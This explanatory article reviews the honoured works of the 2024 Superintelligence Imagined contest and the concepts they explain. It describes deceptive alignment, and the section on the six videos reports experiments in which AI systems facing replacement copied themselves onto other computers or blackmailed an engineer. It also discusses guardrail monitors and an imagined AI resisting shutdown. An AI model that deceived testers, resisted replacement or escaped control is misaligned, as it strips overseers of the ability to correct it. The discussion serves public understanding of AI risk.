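# The Other Honoured Works of the 2024 Superintelligence Imagined Contest

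## What was the contest, and which works did it honour besides Writing Doom?

Superintelligence Imagined was a 2024 international contest for creative works that explain superintelligent AI and its possible dangers to people outside the field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, ran the contest. Its stated aim, in *Our mission*, is to steer powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme risks. When the contest opened, FAD Magazine wrote that FLI was best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI.

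Every entry to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) contest had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The question leaves open how a superintelligence would be dangerous but assumes that it could be. FLI already held that view and wanted works that would convey it to people who had never encountered it. The brief, rules and results are all on FLI's web page, *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024).

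### The ideas the works had to explain

FLI defined a superintelligent system, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), as one that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. A program that can only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat every grandmaster. FLI allowed that a superintelligence could be one very powerful system or many weaker ones working together. Engineers might build it from scratch with new training methods, or a less capable system might design a better version of itself, which would design a better one again, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion.

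The argument that such a system would be dangerous starts from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. A misaligned system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do it by removing the sickest patients. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because somebody notices and fixes it.

Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect worse from a strong AI system. Very different goals call for the same means, such as power, resources and self-preservation. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win at chess will both fail if someone switches them off, so each has a reason to prevent that. The idea is well known to safety researchers but much less familiar elsewhere. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 63% had either never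 heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it at all, but that does not match the paper's table.) Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough. Still, since many specialists did not know the idea, a filmmaker or novelist could hardly expect the public to know it.

Testing a system before release might not reveal deceptive alignment, in which the system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. If a system worked out that its developers retrain any model that disobeys, it could obey throughout testing and stop once it was in use.

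Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule an AI system. For example, a system might have copied itself onto so many computers, in so many countries, that nobody could shut down every copy. Official definitions differ in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people have lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably, so a model that ignored its operators some of the time could qualify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is, but states that misalignment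 makes it more likely.

The last term, existential risk, means a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Field quotes the statement, and FLI cited it in its brief.

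In the brief, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further than the statement, writing that humanity should expect to lose control "by default" if people create agents more capable than humans in every way. FLI acknowledged that this strong claim is disputed. An earlier version of the page for the contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, had a reading list for entrants. It recommended introductions such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, along with three pieces that argue against the danger or collect reasons for doubting it, including *Don't Fear the Terminator* by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. FLI included these three because the audience might be sceptical and entrants might wish to address the objections. Entrants did not have to do so, and none of the three judging criteria directly rewarded it.

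### The 10% forecast

FLI also told entrants that superintelligence might be close. According to the brief, AI researchers saw a 10% chance of such a system by 2027.

The figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the forecast uses answers from 1,714 of them. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of feasibility by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

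FLI noted beside the number that it was a prediction of high-level machine intelligence, which differs from superintelligence as the contest defined it. The survey's milestone is harder to reach in that machines must do every task, including physical work, and do it more cheaply than people. But it is easier in that they are compared with human workers rather than the best living experts. The 10% figure therefore applies only roughly to superintelligence.

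The answers also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The survey asked some respondents instead about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. This group's forecast did not reach 10% until 2037 or 50% until 2116, even though the event sounds nearly the same. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. FLI quoted the earlier of the two dates.

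Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different worry, that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. In the journal version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues answer part of this criticism. They checked who had taken part and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. They also warn that AI experts are not forecasting experts and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide. The best reason to read the 10% as a view of its time is that opinion was changing quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence came forward by thirteen years.

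In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, went much further, putting the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks at 35% to 65% before 2028. Their milestone is closer to FLI's superintelligence than the survey's was, and the deadline is about the same. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Their forecast, published in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is at the early end of expert opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for a lower bar, AI that outdoes most professionals at non-physical work, and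 that date assumes such AI arrives this century.

### Rules, judges and criteria

The contest opened on 31 May 2024 and closed on 31 August, and FLI announced the results on 25 October. Entry was free and open to people of any age in any country. Works could be in almost any medium, as long as they were online and had an English version. The contest received more than 180 entries.

FLI wanted new material, so anything already public before the deadline was ineligible, and entrants had to keep their work private until the announcement. The rule applied to publication, not production, so *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)* qualified even though its anonymous maker had produced part of it before the contest began. Teams of more than five needed FLI's approval. Two of the honoured teams were larger than that, Effct with six members and Seven Sardines with seven. Entrants could use AI-generated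 material if it improved the work, but they had to disclose how and where they used it. FLI did not print those disclosures beside the works, so visitors to the contest page cannot tell which works contain AI-generated material.

Nine judges scored the entries, and most of them came from communications, ethics or policy:

- Eddy Altmann, chief technology officer of Creative Conscience, a nonprofit that runs awards for socially minded creative work
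- Ben Cumming, communications director at FLI
- Beatrice Erkers, who directs the Existential Hope programme at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit
- Alexis Harrell, a graduate student who had studied narrative and data ethics and taught AI governance at BlueDot Impact
- Justin Liang, head of compliance for Google's hardware division
- Sofia Pires, a brand strategist who writes about AI for general readers
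- Elise Racine, an artist and Oxford doctoral candidate who works on the governance of AI
- Emily Schwartz, a communications strategist who ran the media campaign for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen
- Nell Watson, an adviser on AI ethics and the author of *Taming the Machine*

The notice in FAD Magazine also lists Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, as a judge. He is not among the final judges, so Cumming was the only judge from FLI's staff.

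The judges were well equipped to say whether a work would hold an audience, but less equipped to say whether its science was right, since none of the nine biographies describes a working machine-learning researcher. FLI printed extracts from their comments beside each work, signed with first names only. "Eleanor" must be Nell Watson, because the other eight names match the other eight judges. FLI chose the extracts and published no scores with them, so they are better evidence of what the judges noticed than of how they ranked the works.

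The judges had three criteria. The first, and according to FLI the most important, was how effectively a work conveyed the risks of superintelligence to its intended audience. An entry that was weak here was very unlikely to win. The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility, which FLI justified partly by arguing that an unrealistic danger would not persuade anyone to take the issue seriously. The third was accessibility and portability, meaning that a work should reach many kinds of people and be easy to share. For example, FLI suggested an e-book instead of a printed book, or a website that works on a phone.

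### The prizes and the twelve works

The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, offering five prizes of $10,000 each. The judges were so enthusiastic about one entry, *Writing Doom*, that it received an additional grand prize of $20,000, which raised the total from $50,000 to $70,000. *Writing Doom* is a short film by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd about television writers who must make a superintelligence their next villain. The five planned prizes went to other works. Teams had to share their prize among their members.

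FLI also named seven honourable mentions, which won no money but are permanently listed on the contest page. It calls these seven the "runners-up", which a reader might take to mean the five works that came behind *Writing Doom* and won $10,000 each.

| Title | Makers | Country | Format | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *6 Magazine Covers from the Future* | Effct (six members) | USA | Poster series and website | Prize, $10,000 |
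| *How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio* | Dr Waku, with Yoshua Bengio as interviewee | Canada | Video | Prize, $10,000 |
| *Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?* | Zeaus Koh, Nainika Gupta | Singapore, USA | Video | Prize, $10,000 |
| *The Great Plan* | Karl von Wendt | Germany | Multimedia story | Prize, $10,000 |
| *ZARA MARS* | Marcus Eriksen, Vanessa Morrow, Alberto Hidalgo | USA, Argentina | Graphic novel | Prize, $10,000 |
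| *A beginner's guide to Artificial Superintelligence and why it could threaten humanity* | Ramiro Castro | UK | Video | Honourable mention |
| *Beyond Control* | Michael Backlund, Alexandra Sfez | Finland, France | Short story | Honourable mention |
| *Ctrl+Cmd* | Seven Sardines (seven members) | Philippines | Video game | Honourable mention |
| *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)* | Lethal Intelligence (anonymous) | Not stated | Video | Honourable mention |
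| *The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* | Gavin C Raffloer, Aaron Reslink | USA | Video | Honourable mention |
| *This Is Not A Game* | Jurgen Gravestein | Netherlands | Video game (quiz) | Honourable mention |
| *What Comes After the Human Era?* | Troy Bradley | Canada | Video | Honourable mention |

Half of the twelve works are videos, although FLI had told entrants that it would love to see more creative media, such as video games, graphic novels and fiction. Two of the six videos won a prize, compared with three of the other six works (the poster series, the graphic novel and the multimedia story). Both games and the short story received honourable mentions.

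## What happens in the stories, posters and games?

The six honoured works that FLI did not list as videos are three stories, a poster series and two games. Their makers all faced the difficulty that no human writer can work out what a superintelligence would plan or say, because it outperforms the best human experts. Karl von Wendt avoided this problem in *The Great Plan* by never explaining what the AI is planning.

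### *The Great Plan*

Von Wendt, a German novelist, wrote and edited this prize-winning multimedia story for a general audience and composed its music. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, published beside the work, a president announces the Great Plan in a speech, and the audience is ecstatic. Some of the people who have to carry out the plan are less sure, and wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask. Von Wendt says the story is about people's inability to understand the decisions of a superintelligent AI.

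Alexis Harrell, one of the judges, found it approachable for people with no technical background and liked that the plan remains a mystery. Harrell noted that the characters who question the plan worry about the environmental cost of the data centres and about human autonomy. Sofia Pires listed loss of control, surveillance, climate change, inequality and authoritarian rule among the risks it covers. Neither judge criticises it in their printed comment.

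The story's argument is that people would obey a plan because it promised them benefits, even though they could not understand it well enough to judge it. If the plan was harmful, they would find out only from its effects, perhaps after building everything it required.

But people already follow plans they do not understand, and they are usually right to. For example, a patient would be foolish to refuse surgery only because they could not understand the operation.

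The patient can reasonably trust the surgeon because there are checks on what the surgeon does. Another surgeon can give a second opinion, the hospital knows how many earlier patients recovered, and the patient can ask questions, refuse the operation, and sue if it goes wrong. The people in *The Great Plan* are not even allowed to ask questions, which would be a good reason to distrust the plan whoever had drawn it up. Citizens would have much the same complaint if human ministers had written it in secret, so to that extent the story is a warning about authoritarian government.

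With a superintelligence, even permission to ask questions might not help much. Nobody could follow a full answer, and the AI might design a simplified one to persuade people. No human expert could give a competent second opinion. People might still reasonably trust an AI whose last hundred plans had worked, but a deceptively aligned AI would have reason to build the same record. Success with small plans that produce results within a year is also weak evidence that a vast thirty-year plan will work.

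Von Wendt had made a similar comparison in March 2024, before the contest opened. In the interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"), he and Heil discuss why it is hard to get an AI to do what people want, and von Wendt uses the example of building a house. The client may fail to explain what the house should be like, the builder may want to do as little work as possible for the money, and the client may not be able to tell whether the builder has done the job properly, since defects often appear only years later. Von Wendt argues that all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand AI far less well than they understand each other and cannot sue it or put it on trial.

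The interview suggests a use for the data centres, though it does not mention *The Great Plan*. More computing power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so von Wendt argues that an AI might, in the extreme case, cover the world with server farms and cause rapid global warming. People could forbid this when they set the goal, but they might overlook something equally important, just as nobody knew when industrialisation began that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere mattered.

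Von Wendt's greatest worry is an AI that surpasses people in some respects and escapes control by manipulating them. It might get people to do what it wanted, as a dictator does, even if it lacked other human skills, such as frying an egg. Von Wendt took a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups in the field and now writes novels under the name Karl Olsberg. One of them, *Virtua*, has a subtitle that translates as "AI: control is an illusion". He told Heil that he meant the book mainly to entertain and did not see it as educational material.

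He also complained that Germany hardly took the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously. Heil answered that German institutions, including the national ethics council, had studied the risks of AI intensively, but agreed they had paid less attention to this danger. Heil also raised a common suspicion that AI companies talk about speculative future dangers to distract people from present ones. Von Wendt could understand such distrust of Elon Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But he pointed out that many scientists had given the same warning, and he wanted people to debate the arguments instead of the motives.

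Von Wendt thinks the danger from AI comes mainly from general systems that can make long-term plans, and he would stop developing them until people know how to control them. In 2024 he feared that the critical period might begin before the end of the decade. He would let work continue on specialised systems, which he believes could solve almost all scientific and social problems. His favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and which he thinks will never seek power or resist being switched off.

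### *ZARA MARS*

*ZARA MARS*, another prize winner, is a graphic novel set in 2052, as Captain Zara and her crew make the nine-month journey home from Mars. Through a "mindlink", Zara talks with the ship's AI, a sentient superintelligence named Sarvajña, which is Sanskrit for "all-knowing". They discuss how superintelligence evolved, its risks and rewards, and whether it can share human values. They also talk about malicious people, rogue AI, and whether an AI could be benevolent or sentient.

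Marcus Eriksen wrote the book, Alberto Hidalgo illustrated it and Vanessa Morrow designed the website. They made the book for students from high school to college and for their teachers, and supplied a discussion guide. Harrell called the guide an excellent addition because it shows how a teacher could use the book in a classroom. Harrell also praised the artwork and found the predictions relatively accurate, with some sensationalism that readers would expect from a comic.

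Pires liked the educational purpose too, but could not always tell which character was speaking. This is a more serious flaw in a debate than it might be in an adventure story, because readers need to know whether the captain or the ship's AI, Sarvajña, is arguing that an AI can be benevolent. Sarvajña has an interest in the answer, and an untrustworthy AI would give the same reassurances as a trustworthy one. Students could have a good argument about whether to believe Sarvajña, but they would need to know which lines were Sarvajña's.

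Pires also wanted more explanation of protein folding and the Turing test for readers who know little about AI. Protein folding is the problem AlphaFold works on. A machine passes the Turing test if a person exchanging written messages with it cannot tell that it is a machine. A teacher could explain both quickly, but someone reading the book alone would have to look them up.

Making Sarvajña sentient gives the characters more to discuss, but it could mislead students. FLI's definition of superintelligence concerns only what a system can do, so a system could qualify without feeling anything. Von Wendt's account of the danger requires only that an AI have a goal and be able to make plans that take its own existence into account. A student who first learned about the subject from *ZARA MARS* might wrongly conclude that AI is safe until it becomes conscious.

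### *Beyond Control*

Michael Backlund and Alexandra Sfez wrote the short story *Beyond Control* for readers aged 16 to 25 and published it as an e-book in English and French. The story begins when four scientists accidentally create an AI that advances rapidly towards superintelligence. They watch its growth with wonder and terror, and have less and less time to deal with the extreme opinions it provokes.

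People who deliberately build powerful AI could create an uncontrollable one by accident. Von Wendt told Heil that beyond some level of ability, nobody could predict whether a general AI might become uncontrollable, and that nobody knows where this level is. The accident may still seem implausible because four scientists stumble on the AI, whereas the Future of Life Institute's brief for the contest described large companies such as Meta and OpenAI investing huge sums to build AI more capable than people.

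Two judges compared the scientists to children. Beatrice Erkers felt the story was like watching children play with a computer, and thought this was a good analogy. Justin Liang described a balanced debate about harms and benefits, seen "through the lens of children". The comparison works because a child can start a machine without understanding it. The scientists are worse off in one respect, since a child can usually call an adult who does understand.

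Backlund and Sfez drew on their own experience to make the story relatable, and on real data to make it credible. The website gives references in footnotes, which both judges praised. Footnotes can show that a detail about AI is true, or that researchers take a danger seriously, but not that events would unfold as they do in the plot. A reader who sees many footnotes may therefore find the plot more plausible than the sources justify.

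The story ends with some hope. Erkers, who runs the Existential Hope programme, was especially pleased that it is "not all doomy". A hopeful ending may stop young readers from deciding that nothing can be done, but it may also leave them thinking that the problem will solve itself. Hope is most useful here if it comes from the characters' decisions rather than from luck, because readers can imitate those decisions.

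### *6 Magazine Covers from the Future*

Effct's prize-winning posters imitate the covers of future magazines. They depict the rise of superintelligence and the existential threats it poses. Effct made them for policymakers, technologists and the public. The team members were Nick Brown, Lauren Sheil, John Boughey, Isaac Bilmes, Emma Morey and Nathan Truong. Two are listed as interns, and the others have roles in project management, marketing, client accounts and production.

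Each cover comes with a description and a list of works cited, which Effct included to ensure scientific accuracy. Effct's summary does not date the covers or describe the events on them, so it contains no checkable predictions.

A magazine cover presents a forecast effectively because it looks like news. Readers see a possible event as though it had already happened, without having to follow an argument. But a cover cannot easily convey doubt, so an event with a one in twenty chance looks as certain as one that is almost sure to happen. The works cited may show that experts consider an event possible, but no source can show that it will happen.

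A magazine cover cannot plausibly report human extinction, because somebody has to be alive to print it. The format is better suited to events that might lead up to a catastrophe, such as a government handing a decision to an AI or a company failing to shut one down.

Eddy Altmann found the project informative and engaging, and thought it conveyed the complexity of the issues without overloading people. Emily Schwartz liked its simplicity and the nostalgia of magazine covers. Schwartz also thought the posters would be easy to translate and could work as large displays or social media posts. On social media, though, people might share a cover without the description and sources that Effct supplied to support its alarming headline.

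### *Ctrl+Cmd*

In the two games, the audience makes decisions. *Ctrl+Cmd* (Santos, Locsin and colleagues, 2024) puts the player in charge of a technology company. The player chooses the direction of its AI research and tries to make its AI more capable while balancing the effects on society. The player has a goal to reach before their term as leader ends, and the game then shows how their decisions affected the company and the world. The makers, who call themselves Seven Sardines, list the game as still in development. It runs in a web browser or on Windows.

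The scoring includes a measure called "benefit to humanity", which depends on the AI projects the player pursues. Liang enjoyed the game, found the interface very easy to use and gave it high marks for creativity and accessibility. But the link between the projects and the score seemed ambiguous and sometimes faulty. Nearly all technological progress appeared to make humanity worse off, and Liang was confused about how the risks led to the harms.

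This is a serious objection, because players learn from a game's rules. If almost every project lowers the score, they learn that progress is bad, but not which research is dangerous or why. Von Wendt's distinction between specialised and general AI suggests a more informative rule. A project like AlphaFold could raise the score with little danger, while a general system that made long-term plans could also raise it but put everything at risk.

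The timing of the harm also matters. A misaligned AI that hid its goals might cure diseases and make the company rich for years, so the benefit score would rise until people lost control. A score that falls from the start gives players an early warning that they might not get in reality. But if the harm appeared only at the end, players might not connect it with their much earlier decisions.

Erkers called *Ctrl+Cmd* an ambitious and very well-made prototype, but found it a bit time-consuming and unsuitable for people who are not used to games. Santos and colleagues report that the average session lasts only a few minutes. Learning the rules may be a bigger obstacle for newcomers than the length.

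### *This Is Not A Game*

In Jurgen Gravestein's quiz, the player answers 18 multiple-choice questions in four missions: five on myths, five on risks, five on hopes and three on fears. A wrong answer brings up a screen with a message that the player is dead and an option to continue. The player saves humanity by completing all four missions.

Gravestein (2024) built the quiz *Superintelligence* on Genially, a website for making interactive presentations. It is for a broad audience and has plenty of jokes. One question asks which jobs superintelligence will affect, and the options include "All jobs but mine". Gravestein, a Dutch writer, also writes the newsletter *Teaching computers how to talk*, which has covered the tendency of AI models to make things up and warned readers that AI is not their friend.

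According to the introduction, everyone should understand the risks of superintelligence because the chance that people will create it "is not zero". This is a weak reason by itself, since the chance of almost anything is above zero. The argument is incomplete without the claim that the harm could be enormous, which the player sees later, in the mission on risks.

Harrell found the quiz accurate and approachable, and particularly liked that players can pick up where they left off after a mistake. This also lets them finish without knowing any of the answers. Each question has three options, so if only one is correct, a player who guesses and never repeats a mistake will make one wrong guess per question on average. That player would die about 18 times before saving humanity. Ben Cumming enjoyed the retro style and thought the questions were challenging enough, but wanted the game to explain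 correct answers so that players would learn more.

How much an explanation would add depends on the question. One question is what deceptive alignment means, and the options are that AI can persuade people, tell when someone is lying, or appear safe when it is not. The answer is settled because the third option is the definition, so a player who guesses it has learned something true.

Another question is what superintelligent AI "might" lead to in medicine, and the options are the elimination of all diseases, faster discovery of new drugs, or the replacement of all doctors. Faster drug discovery is the most cautious option, but the word "might" makes the others hard to rule out, since a superintelligence might well replace doctors, or at least most of what they do. Faster drug discovery does not require superintelligence. Von Wendt credited AlphaFold, a specialised system, with greatly advancing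 pharmaceutical research by early 2024.

The question about control asks whether controlling superintelligent AI will be "challenging", "impossible" or "easy", and it has no settled answer. On the discussion site LessWrong, von Wendt has replied to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI is easy to control, though an argument about AI in general may not extend to superintelligence. The subtitle of *Virtua* suggests that control is impossible. Yet von Wendt wants a pause until people learn how to control general AI, which would make little sense if they never could. "Challenging" is the safest choice because it is vague enough to describe either a problem that engineers will solve in five years or one that they won't solve for a century.

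An explanation after this question could show players why informed people disagree. The sceptical pieces on the Future of Life Institute's reading list would have suited it: *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and David Krueger's list of reasons why people reject the case for existential risk from AI.

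## How do the six videos explain the danger?

The narrators of the six honoured videos have time to explain the danger, whereas players of Gravestein's quiz learn only whether their answers are right. Ramiro Castro explains it through a single story, in which a superintelligent AI named Messi wipes out humanity without meaning any harm.

### Extinction without malice

Castro, a writer and animator in the UK, made *A beginner's guide to Artificial Superintelligence and why it could threaten humanity* for people who know little or nothing about AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Castro explains what AI is, how it could help people and what superintelligence is. Castro then illustrates the danger with a playful metaphor about a well-known footballer. Elise Racine, one of the judges, described the footballer, Messi, as an AI whose goals conflict with human survival.

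Neither Castro's summary nor Racine's comment includes Messi's goal, but the argument works for many goals. Suppose that Messi's only goal is to win as many football matches as possible. The argument then has five premises:

1. Messi is superintelligent, so it can make and carry out plans better than any person can.
2. Messi's goal gives no weight to human survival. Messi does not hate people, but it is indifferent to them.
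3. Messi can always win more matches if it has more land, energy and machines.
4. People need some of the same resources, and will die if Messi takes enough of them.
5. People cannot stop Messi in time.

Matches against human teams take time to arrange, and the humans occasionally win, so Messi builds its own opponents and makes them bad at football. It then needs pitches for the matches, factories to make more opponents and power stations to run them all. It builds pitches on farmland because the land is flat. When people notice that food is running short, they try to switch Messi off, but Messi has anticipated this because it cannot win matches while it is off.

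*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, describes two ways the fourth premise can come true. A superintelligence such as Messi might deliberately kill people to secure resources. Or it might kill them as a side effect, without intending harm, because the clean air, water and stable climate they depend on get in its way. Racine wrote that the extinction in Castro's video is unintentional, which fits the second case better, as does von Wendt's AI that covers the world with server farms.

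The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because an AI able to outwit all of humanity would surely understand that whoever asked for football victories did not want everybody dead. But Messi could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a fraudster knows that a pensioner wants to keep their savings but steals them anyway.

This answer relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The philosopher Young E. Rhee of Dongguk University has challenged it. Fudan University reported Rhee's talk under a heading about how embodiment dismantles "the myth of orthogonal intelligence". Embodiment means having a body and acting in the world with it. If general intelligence requires a body, then the body's needs might limit the goals an intelligent being can have. But to remove the danger, those needs would have to rule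 out every dangerous goal, and it is hard to see why they would, since tigers have bodies and are still indifferent to human survival.

A more practical objection is that nobody would build Messi. Engineers train today's leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, then reward them for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests. A superintelligence trained this way would probably give some weight to human life. People need only a tiny share of the energy and materials that a superintelligence could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for keeping them alive might lead Messi to build its pitches elsewhere.

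Engineers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and several different goals might produce the same behaviour in training. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who appears in another of the honoured videos, told the World Economic Forum's podcast that AI systems have "goals that we did not put in". He described experiments in which AI systems saw that a new version would replace them. They might then hack other computers to copy themselves, or blackmail the engineer responsible for the change.

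The experiments are poor evidence of how often AI systems would behave like this in ordinary use, because researchers arranged these situations. They are better evidence that training can leave a system with goals its makers did not intend. They also support the fifth premise, since an AI that copies itself is hard to switch off.

A viewer can therefore accept that an AI could cause extinction without malice and still doubt that extinction is likely. How likely it is depends mostly on whether training can reliably give an AI some concern for people. Engineers can test current systems for this concern, but a deceptively aligned superintelligence would pass the same tests.

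Racine thought the Messi example was exaggerated but reflected common discussions in AI safety research, and wanted Castro to add a few more examples. These would help because a viewer who decides that nobody would build a football-obsessed superintelligence may dismiss the whole subject. A second example could involve several AIs, since the LessWrong essay also warns that conflict between superintelligences could make the Earth uninhabitable.

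Justin Liang called the video superbly written and well produced, and found its characters and examples relatable, although the soundtrack made it sound more like a commercial than a short film.

Castro ends by saying that AI should empower humanity, that innovation in AI needs protecting and that the public should have a say. The public could not align Messi, but it could influence whether a company was allowed to build it. In that decision, protecting innovation could conflict with safety. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University whose talk Fudan University also reported, would limit the growth of AI to controllable applications that serve people. Liu compared relying on more general AI to solve the world's problems to "extinguishing fire with gunpowder". Liu's limit, like von Wendt's preference for specialised systems, would rule out Messi while protecting a great deal of innovation.

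### Misuse, replacement and manipulation

Nobody wants the disaster in Castro's story, but *How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio*, one of the two prize-winning videos, also deals with people who use AI to do harm on purpose. Dr Waku, who runs a YouTube channel under that name in Canada, wrote, filmed and produced it for the general public. It combines an interview with Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, with an account of some of his ideas. Dr Waku says Bengio would probably not have taken part without the contest.

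According to Racine, the video covers misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Separating misuse from misalignment is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If engineers learned to make an AI do exactly what its user intended, Messi would be harmless in the hands of a football fan, but a terrorist who wanted to make a biological weapon would have a more dependable assistant. To prevent misuse, the engineers would also have to make the AI refuse some orders, or somebody would have to keep it away from the terrorist.

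Racine thought the video was accurate and clear, liked its attention to the difficulties that AI developers really face, and thought Bengio's authority made it more credible. That last view is reasonable up to a point, because a leading researcher is less likely than most people to misunderstand how AI works. But Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and LeCun co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*, one of the sceptical pieces on the Future of Life Institute's reading list. Viewers who relied only on eminence could side with either Bengio or LeCun, so they need to understand the arguments to choose between them.

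Dr Waku's summary mentions no remedy, but Bengio has since proposed one. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that AI agents might preserve themselves, deceive people and escape control, and that developers should guard against this with "Scientist AIs". In an interview with the Italian broadcaster Rai (2026), he said he worried most about increasingly powerful governments using AI to destroy democracies.

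An AI agent acts in the world to reach a goal, whereas a Scientist AI would only try to understand the world. It could act as a guardrail for an agent. For instance, it might estimate the chance that the agent's next action would hurt somebody, so that the operators could block the action if the chance was too high. If the estimates were accurate, the guardrail might stop Messi at the first farm.

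A guardrail would help much less with the danger that worries Bengio most, since a government that wanted to use AI against its citizens could remove it. Bengio also calls for regulation. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that people should try several approaches because the stakes are so high, and that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable.

The 1% remark is relevant to viewers who find the story of Messi improbable. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a viewer could support precautions against extinction without expecting it. The argument still requires some reason to think that the chance is as high as 1%, and the right precautions also depend on the harm they would do. For example, a pause that delayed a cure for cancer by ten years would also lead to deaths.

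Gavin C Raffloer and Aaron Reslink, two Americans, made *The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence*. Raffloer wrote and narrated it, and Reslink illustrated and edited it. The nine-minute video explains how AI has developed and what alignment means, and gives examples of how a superintelligence could replace, out-manoeuvre or manipulate people.

People can't stop an AI that out-manoeuvres them, and they may not want to stop one that manipulates them. Replacement is different because it could happen without any scheming by the AI. For example, a power company might let an AI balance its grid because the AI was cheaper and made fewer mistakes. Twenty years later, few of its engineers would remember how to do the job. The company could still switch the AI off, but doing so would black out the country. Each decision along the way could be sensible, which makes this route to losing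 control harder to notice than Messi's and perhaps easier for a newcomer to believe.

Beatrice Erkers thought the video explained the risks in a reasonable way, and liked that it also covered benefits. Erkers liked the illustrations too, but wanted some colour in them. Nell Watson praised the voice-over and the art, and thought the video could be compelling with more polish. Raffloer and Reslink end their video with a call to action and links to groups concerned with alignment.

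### Young viewers and the long view

Zeaus Koh (Singapore) and Nainika Gupta (USA) made the other prize-winning video, *Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?*, for a young audience. It comes from Young Asian Scientists, an independent studio run by young people who want to make science and technology accessible to young Asians. Koh researched, wrote and narrated the video, Gupta illustrated it and made the props, and both edited it. They use LEGO stop-motion, animation and skits to explain what superintelligence is, how people might reach it and what might follow.

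Erkers liked the video's personal feel and singled out an example about birds. The printed comment does not describe the example, and writers on AI have used birds to make quite different points. One is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine might be intelligent without thinking as people do. This comparison helps a child see how superintelligence could be possible. The fable that opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helps them see why it could be dangerous. In it, some sparrows decide to find an owl to work for them, and put off the question of how to tame it until they have one.

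The two outcomes in the title, the end of humanity and a golden age, could come from the same abilities. An AI that understood human biology well enough to cure every disease would also understand it well enough to design a new one. A list of the wonderful or terrible things superintelligence could do therefore doesn't show whether it would be safe.

Watson found the video detailed, funny and quite compelling, with good takeaways. Erkers called the recommendations at the end very constructive. Good recommendations are especially valuable in a video for teenagers, because they may have just learned that humanity could end and most of them are too young to vote.

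In *What Comes After the Human Era?*, Canadian producer and editor Troy Bradley relates superintelligence to humanity's distant past and future. He makes the ideas more tangible by describing one of the "countless possible futures". That phrase is a useful precaution, because detailed stories tend to seem more likely than vague ones even though each added detail makes them less likely. The detail in Effct's magazine covers can mislead viewers in the same way.

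Erkers liked the way Bradley zooms out to a scale of millions of years, where the arrival of a new kind of intelligence might look like the next step in evolution. Seeing it that way could help viewers take it seriously, but it could also make them fatalistic. People need not accept their own extinction just because most species have died out, and unlike any earlier species, they can discuss in advance whether to build their successor.

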